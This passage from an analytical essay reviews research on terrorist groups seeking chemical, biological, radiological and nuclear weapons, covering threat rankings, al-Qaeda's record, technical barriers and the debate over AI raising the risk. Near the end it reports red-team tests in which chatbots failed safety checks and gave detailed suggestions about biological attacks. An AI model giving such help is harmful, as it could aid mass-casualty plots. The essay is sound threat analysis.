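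A made-up example shows how such small numbers affect a comparison of 140 groups. Suppose 20 of them attacked cultural sites and five of those 20 pursued CBRN weapons, compared with five of the other 120. The rates would be 25 per cent and about 4 per cent. If the reports about two of the first five groups turned out to be false, the first rate would drop to 15 per cent. Groups that attacked cultural sites would still have the higher rate, but the size of the gap would depend on a couple of doubtful news stories. Findings from such models are useful for deciding which groups to examine more closely, but much less useful for estimating how dangerous a particular group is.

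The small number of cases also makes it hard to tell whether pursuit and use have different causes. The START team fitted a separate model of chemical weapons use among groups already seeking them. That model had at most the same 15 cases of use as the main model. In *Breaking taboos*, the same behaviour predicted both pursuit and use.

Ackerman's count of perpetrators suggests that how far motive explains use depends on the weapon. Of the well-documented chemical perpetrators, 69 per cent used the weapons they sought, compared with only 11 of the 44 biological ones (25 per cent). The reasons for pursuing chemical weapons may therefore also explain most of their use, while ability probably matters much more once a group has decided to pursue biological agents.

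### A ranking of threats up to 2022

The 2014 START team also tried to name the likeliest attackers. For the qualitative strand of the work, which Ackerman wrote up, the researchers drew 199 warning signs from the literature and checked which of them applied to more than 40 groups and types of group. They gave each sign a score for its strength and subtracted points for signs that pointed the other way. They then combined the totals for motivation and capability in four different ways and debated the results. These were the top five:

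| Rank | Chemical attack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disgruntled scientists or technicians | Disgruntled scientists or technicians |
| 2 | Al-Nusra Front | Hezbollah |
| 3 | Al-Qaeda's central organisation | Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula |
| 4 | Hezbollah | Apocalyptic cult |
| 5 | Islamic State | Al-Nusra Front |

Disgruntled scientists are at the top of both columns, although the team did not score them because their motives were too varied. The team added them during the final discussion, after several members argued that they were a major threat and perhaps the main one. The other rankings depended partly on the formula used. La Familia Michoacana, a Mexican drug-trafficking group, was in the top ten when the researchers combined raw scores but 19th or 20th when they combined ranks.

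Hezbollah ranked second for biological weapons even though Bale, in the same report, thought it unlikely to risk such an attack. Its strong capabilities probably explain its rank. If so, the ranking had the same weakness as the threat equation, in which strong capabilities can make up for a doubtful motive.

Ackerman and colleagues meant this ranking to reflect conventional wisdom and designed their expert workshop partly to challenge it. The forecast concerned attacks on American targets that would physically injure more than 50 people or cause lasting disruption across a region. It is almost impossible to test on those terms because START has added so few American attacks of any size since 2014.

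The Islamic State, which the team ranked fifth for chemical weapons, went on to carry out the largest chemical campaign of the period. The team finished its report in January 2014, months before the group seized much of northern Iraq. Ackerman and Jacome wrote that the group returned to its predecessors' chemical ambitions in 2014, once it was competing for territory across the region and could seize or make military equipment. The researchers had identified a group with the motive, but they could not predict from its traits how quickly its opportunities would change.

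The top entry is even harder to judge because START's main database leaves out scientists with a purely private grudge.

### Al-Qaeda's declared intent

Al-Qaeda is the best-known case of a group that said it wanted these weapons and then tried to get them. Ackerman counted more than 50 reports of its attempts to obtain, produce or use chemical and biological weapons. Harmouch, who runs a security research consultancy, describes its laboratories in Afghanistan, its recruitment of trained scientists and its contacts with retired Pakistani nuclear scientists. She also writes that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s and that a test found it genuine. The uranium may not have been usable in a weapon, but the purchase is good evidence that the group was trying to get one.

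Bin Laden's declaration that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty is a poor example of a statement predicting behaviour. He made it in 1998, two years after leaving Sudan, where al-Qaeda's pursuit of them had probably already begun. In Iraq, al-Zarqawi's successor publicly called for scientists to join the jihad in 2006, a year before the chlorine attacks, but the network had already planned its chemical attack in Jordan. Both statements confirmed an interest that the group had already shown by its actions.

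Statements can also mislead. The Islamic State claimed it could smuggle a nuclear weapon into the United States, but there is no known attempt. To measure how well such statements predict pursuit, researchers would need to know how many groups made them and did nothing, and how many pursued the weapons without saying so. Al-Qaeda's record alone cannot provide those numbers, but it suggests that a statement deserves more weight when the group is also recruiting specialists or spending money.

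In December 2025 Harmouch argued that the danger from al-Qaeda had returned. She wrote that recent publications had reaffirmed its resolve to acquire and use WMD, while the group had regained safe havens, American intelligence had lost much of its ability to monitor them, and technology with both civilian and military uses had spread. In her account, al-Qaeda always had the ambition and even the technical ability, but it failed to attack the United States with WMD because the United States and its allies destroyed its laboratories, killed its specialists and disrupted its plots. If she is right, the threat should grow as that pressure eases.

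The Afghan programme is Harmouch's best evidence, since only the American invasion stopped al-Qaeda's work on anthrax. But nobody knows whether that work would have produced a usable weapon. She also quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who credited American agencies with preventing any al-Qaeda attack on the United States after 2001. Morell knew the intelligence well, but he was judging his own agency's work.

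The evidence of new intent is weaker than the evidence from the 1990s. In June 2025 Ibrahim al-Qosi, a senior figure in al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, said that preparations were under way for attacks on the United States that would surpass 11 September. As Harmouch describes it, the statement was about the scale of the attacks, and the 2001 attacks required no CBRN weapon. Treating it as evidence of a CBRN plan would be the kind of inference that Bale and Ackerman warned against.

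Harmouch could still be right even though START's database lists no recent al-Qaeda attacks, because a programme in a safe haven could stay hidden for years, as al-Qaeda's largely did before 2001. This possibility supports her call for closer surveillance more than her claim that the worst danger has already returned. New laboratories, purchases or recruited specialists would be much better evidence of a revived programme than another threat from the group.

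## Why mass-casualty attacks are hard, and what could change that

A revived al-Qaeda programme would face the same obstacles as the one the group lost in 2001. Its members would have to get a harm agent, make or collect enough of it, and deliver it to many people at once. A group can succeed at one of these stages and still fail at the next, and which stage is hardest depends on the kind of weapon.

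### Obtaining, producing and delivering

The main obstacle to a nuclear attack is acquiring the weapon or the material to make one. Ackerman and Jacome reported that experts considered making weapons-grade uranium or plutonium too complex, too expensive and too easy to detect for any known terrorist organisation. A group would therefore have to get the material, or a complete weapon, from a state, and states guard their warheads more closely than almost anything else they own. Delivery matters less than for other weapons, because even a badly placed nuclear explosion would be a catastrophe.

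Radioactive material is much easier to find, since hospitals and industry use it widely, but it is hard to cause great harm with. Ackerman and Jacome judged that only the largest and most complex radiological attacks would reach the WMD level. They also noted that reported losses of high-risk material had doubled since 2010, while START had recorded only one radiological event since 2012. If a shortage of material were the main obstacle, the extra losses should have led to more plots.

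Chemical weapons involve a trade-off between availability and toxicity. Common industrial chemicals are easy to find, but killing on a WMD scale would take a very large volume. Nerve agents are far more toxic, so an attacker would need less, but making them takes advanced training and endangers the makers. A small attack avoids both problems. The National Academies found that most people who plotted a chemical attack managed to get an agent and make some sort of weapon, so the main barrier is getting from a crude weapon to one that could kill large numbers.

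Quantity limits an attacker less with a contagious pathogen, because the disease can spread by itself. But a pathogen is alive, and it has to remain able to cause disease through production, transport and release. A group may learn that it has failed only when nobody falls ill. Many plotters have instead chosen toxins, which are simpler but not contagious.

Ackerman and Jacome concluded that a true WMD was probably out of reach for non-state actors in all but a few scenarios. The exceptions were the release of hazardous material already stored near a city and the very unlikely acquisition of a working nuclear or biological weapon from a state. In both cases, someone else would already have done the hardest part, which is producing the material or weapon. They thought existing security measures could prevent both if governments maintained them.

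### Money, staff and territory were not enough

Aum Shinrikyo had wealth, thousands of followers and trained scientists, and for years the Japanese police left it largely alone. START's data to 2020, which the National Academies used, list 28 chemical events involving the cult, 16 of which involved actual use. Its biological experiments between 1990 and 1995 all failed. Its most notorious attack, on the Tokyo subway, injured more than 1,000 people but killed only about a dozen.

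Some of the reasons were organisational. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) list chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the cult's projects, along with a device for causing earthquakes. Even a rich organisation would struggle to master such different technologies at once. Asahara's beliefs drove these choices, and followers who regarded him as divine could not easily tell him that a project was going badly. The cult also rushed the Tokyo attack, when it was expecting police raids.

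The Islamic State had more money and people than Aum, governed territory, and could seize military equipment and work in the open. The same data list 43 chemical events for the group, including 31 in which it used chemical weapons, but these attacks killed far fewer people than its guns and bombs. It was also fighting a war on several fronts, so engineers working on chemical weapons were unavailable to work on weapons that were already effective. The National Academies included this kind of tradeoff, and the pressure to keep up the pace of attacks, among the reasons terrorists avoid unconventional weapons.

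Ackerman and Jacome wrote that by 2018 the Islamic State had been "shattered" as a territorial force and had lost much of its capability. They worried more about foreign fighters who might take their experience home, though they expected any resulting attacks to have local effects.

Both organisations used chemical weapons repeatedly without killing people on a mass scale. Two cases cannot prove that a third group would also fail, but they are strong evidence that a determined group needs more than money and a few scientists.

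### What armed groups have managed to build

Some armed groups have overcome very difficult engineering problems. In the concluding paper of the *Designing Danger* studies, Ackerman (2016) compared six efforts: the Provisional IRA's mortars, Aum's chemical and nuclear programmes, the submarines of the Colombian rebel group FARC, the Zetas crime syndicate's radio network in Mexico, Hamas's tunnels from Gaza, and the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. He found "genuinely impressive feats of engineering", often by people hiding from the security forces, but he also found that success was not guaranteed.

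Ackerman and Jacome later named four conditions that can lead to success:

- the group is willing and able to commit substantial resources for a long time;
- it has technical expertise or can develop it;
- it has a safe haven to work in;
- its culture encourages learning.

START's summary of the 2016 comparison adds a taste for risk and persistence after setbacks. According to the summary, groups are most likely to begin such a project when their circumstances change, their existing technology is no longer adequate, and they cannot get what they need from outside. This arguably happened to the IRA, FARC and the Zetas.

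Ackerman presented these findings as hypotheses for others to confirm. The comparison included only groups that had attempted something difficult, so it could not show how many others had the same advantages and never tried. Aum had money, expertise, a tolerance for risk and somewhere to work, and it kept going after repeated failures, but it did not produce a weapon that killed on a large scale, which suggests that the advantages on the list are not always enough.

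Researchers also disagree about how much a safe haven matters. Rasmussen and Hafez's *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect* (2010) reports on a workshop, which Ackerman attended, about seven innovative attacks or campaigns. The participants gave safe havens little weight because these seemed neither necessary nor sufficient for innovation. But their cases included the Oklahoma City and London bombings, which small groups prepared without a large research programme. A safe haven probably matters more for work that requires years and specialised equipment. That would support Harmouch's concern about al-Qaeda's new refuges, although a refuge would meet only one of Ackerman's four conditions.

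Success with mortars or submarines may not carry over to CBRN weapons. In *The Provisional Irish Republican Army*, Ackerman traced mortar development across almost all of the group's operational life. Its engineers could see whether a mortar had fired and where the shell had landed, and use what they learned in the next design. Even an inaccurate mortar had some military value. FARC's submarines also had a commercial use, smuggling cocaine. A group working on a pathogen gets much less useful feedback, and a partial success may be worth nothing to it.

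In a chapter of the workshop report, Ackerman distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes with experience. Successful innovation generally requires both. IRA members could draw much of their know-how from ordinary engineering trades, but few recruits to any violent group have spent years handling dangerous pathogens.

Most innovations combine things that already exist, so Ackerman did not conclude that a terrorist group would need a genius to succeed. It may need only someone alert enough to see a new combination. Combining existing things makes a new weapon easier to think of, but not necessarily easier to build.

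### Awareness, decision and acquisition

Ackerman's Terrorist Technology Adoption Model (T-TAM) covers both motive and ability. To adopt a technology, a group must become aware of it, decide to pursue it, and succeed in acquiring it. At each of these three steps, an analyst considers the technology, the group, its surroundings and what other groups have done before.

An earlier START study, *More Bang for the Buck*, suggests that the first gate is the easiest. It found that terrorists were likely to recognise the usefulness of new technologies quickly, through their own searches, trial and error, other groups' examples or people who promote an idea. However, resistance inside the organisation could be very strong, and using a technology as a true WMD would require knowledge as well as equipment.

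An example with invented numbers illustrates the logic. Suppose that a group has a 0.9 chance of becoming aware of a technology. If it is aware, the chance that it decides to pursue the technology is 0.05, and if it does so, the chance that it succeeds is 0.1. The chance of passing all three gates is:

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0045, or 4.5 in 1,000

If new equipment doubles the last term to 0.2, the result doubles to 9 in 1,000. More publicity would make little difference in this example, because awareness cannot rise above 1. If a group would never choose the weapon, the middle term is zero, and better equipment does not change the result.

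The terms may not stay independent, though. A group that avoided a weapon because it looked too difficult might reconsider once it became easier. If the chance that the group decides to pursue the weapon also doubled, to 0.1, the overall chance would rise to 18 in 1,000, four times the original figure. So an analyst cannot assume that a group's past lack of interest will last.

Ackerman and Jacome concluded from the model that the danger lies in particular pairs of groups and technologies. If only a handful of groups would ever adopt a technology, governments do better to watch those groups than to restrict everyone's access to it. If many groups would want it and could easily get it, controls on the technology itself make more sense. Choosing between these approaches is difficult because it requires estimating in advance how many groups would adopt the technology.

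Experts in the START study thought that terrorists would more likely than not be able to get the raw materials and equipment for a biological WMD by the end of 2010, and the expertise for biological and nuclear ones by 2014. Those dates passed without an unequivocal WMD attack. This does not prove the experts wrong, because they were forecasting what terrorists could acquire, not what they would do, but it gives little support to their timetable.

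Ackerman and Jacome also warned that one successful WMD attack, even a lucky one, could prompt others. It would prove that a non-state actor could carry one out, removing some of the uncertainty that deters groups. They compared this to how several jihadist groups quickly adopted drones as weapons after others had used them.

The comparison has limits because a group can buy a drone, while an attack that succeeded by luck might be very hard to repeat. Aum's attack on Tokyo was famous, yet no other group has released a nerve agent in a city on a similar scale. Imitation would probably raise the number of groups that tried more than the share that succeeded. That would still be dangerous, since with more attempts, one is more likely to work.

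### Cheaper tools and artificial intelligence

In 2018 Ackerman and Jacome expected technology to lower the barriers to mass-casualty attacks. They were more concerned about how quickly new tools become ordinary commercial products than about scientific breakthroughs, because most terrorists are nowhere near the cutting edge. Smaller, more automated equipment could reduce the skill, space and danger involved in production, and online courses could give people in remote areas a basic technical education. They expected some of the same advances to help defenders, through new medicines and more sensitive detectors, but thought that technology favoured attackers on balance.

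Kallenborn and Ackerman asked whether terrorists could destroy humanity or cause civilisation to collapse worldwide. They concluded that this was extremely unlikely in the near to medium term. A few groups had wanted to do it, but their abilities had fallen far short. Engineered pathogens were the only existing weapons that terrorists could even plausibly make and use on their own to cause harm on that scale, and experts disagreed about how soon the remaining technical obstacles would be overcome.

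They also described two indirect routes. Terrorists could sabotage a measure that protects humanity from some other disaster, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. This might not take much skill, but it would matter only if an asteroid was already on its way. An attack could also do damage through the response it provoked. If governments reacted to a biological attack by severely restricting research, scientists might later be unable to cope with a natural pandemic.

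Given their argument about motive, technology that empowers individuals is a particular concern. Among eight billion people, a few will almost certainly want to end the world. Such a person would currently find it very hard to succeed alone, and could get help only from a group whose members share the aim, which few ideologies encourage. A technology that let one person do the work of a skilled team would remove much of this protection.

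AI might make mass-casualty attacks easier. In an interview with Stone (2023), *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, Ackerman called AI a "force multiplier" that could give a small group the leverage it lacked. He thought it might be extremely difficult for terrorists to create an AI that set out to destroy humanity, and called the idea "highly speculative". The AI needed for it did not exist, and he said it could be five years away, 50 years away or never arrive. He described the paper as largely a thought experiment and said he would not lose sleep over the threat at that moment.

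Ackerman made those remarks in September 2023, and AI systems have become far more capable since. Terrorists now use them, though the reported cases mostly concern propaganda and conventional weapons. In September 2026, the defence analyst Ryan Brobst reported in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that the Islamic State had given supporters a guide to AI tools and that some of its operatives had consulted AI about bombs. He also cited a study that found the Nigerian group Boko Haram was using AI to plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons. Brobst argued that AI was most likely to make conventional attacks deadlier, because incompetence and poor logistics are major reasons such attacks fail.

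*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a policy brief from the Washington research institute CSIS, similarly predicts that AI will reinforce existing trends, such as violence by lone actors, rather than create entirely new forms of terrorism. It also predicts that AI will strengthen governments' counterterrorism. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, stated in *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026) that terrorists were increasingly using language models to scale up weapons development. The news report it cites for this is about Boko Haram, so it is not evidence of a CBRN programme.

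Tests of the AI models themselves are more worrying. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported that three in five models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism. Alexe's *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (2026) described a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts tested public chatbots and received detailed suggestions about biological attacks. Alexe argued that such systems could help people move faster from intent to a feasible plot involving a toxin.

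These tests are good evidence that safeguards fail, but weaker evidence about how many more people could carry out an attack, because an untrained person may not recognise a correct answer that an expert would. Still, unlike a written manual, AI lets a user describe a problem and ask what went wrong, as a trainee would ask an experienced colleague. This bears on Ackerman's point about tacit knowledge, because AI may replace some of the expertise that small groups lack, even though it does not by itself supply materials or a safe place to work. START's event data stop at the end of 2024, so they cannot yet settle how much this matters.

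### The dispute over hype

In *Possible Is Not Plausible* (August 2026), Arnold and Mauroni say they think such scenarios have taken over the debate about unconventional weapons, which has become "so fantastical as to be unserious". While hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons dominated the headlines, Russia was using a chemical agent in Ukraine and the Chinese military was rethinking biological warfare. They say people from other fields led the discussion after 11 September and drowned out the specialists, and that this is happening again. The US government has also closed several forums where technical experts advised policymakers. Arnold and Mauroni want officials to make more use of data on current trends.

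Their case is strongest on which threats should get attention. An official who prepares only for an engineered plague may be unready for the chemical attacks that actually happen. But current trends are a poor guide to a technology that could break them, and a scenario may be possible even if it is overused in public debate.

A month later, Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, agreed about the past, calling the Bush administration's preoccupation with terrorists armed with WMD hype that helped take the United States to war in Iraq. He disagreed about the future because he expects AI and synthetic biology to make it likely that terrorists, who are often well educated, will be able to create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not. He finds this warning more credible because it comes from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians.

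Those leaders know what their systems can do, and a warning that invites regulation may be against their commercial interests. But they also benefit when people believe their products are powerful, and they have no special knowledge of what terrorists want or how well terrorists work together. Education is also not a new advantage for terrorists. Aum had trained scientists, and its biological programme still failed.

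Ackerman agrees with Arnold and Mauroni that people have exaggerated the threat. He and Jacome called some of the hype "overblown", and he has spent much of his career collecting the kind of data that Arnold and Mauroni want officials to use. He also agrees with Bergen that the barriers are falling. In 2018 he and Jacome wrote that governments had a shrinking period in which to prepare, and they expected attackers to hold "a stronger hand" in future.

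T-TAM also identifies a gap in Bergen's argument, which is mainly about acquisition. If AI makes pathogens easier to create, the danger grows first among the few groups and individuals who already want them. How far it spreads beyond them depends on how many other groups, most of which have been content with guns and bombs, decide they want pathogens too.
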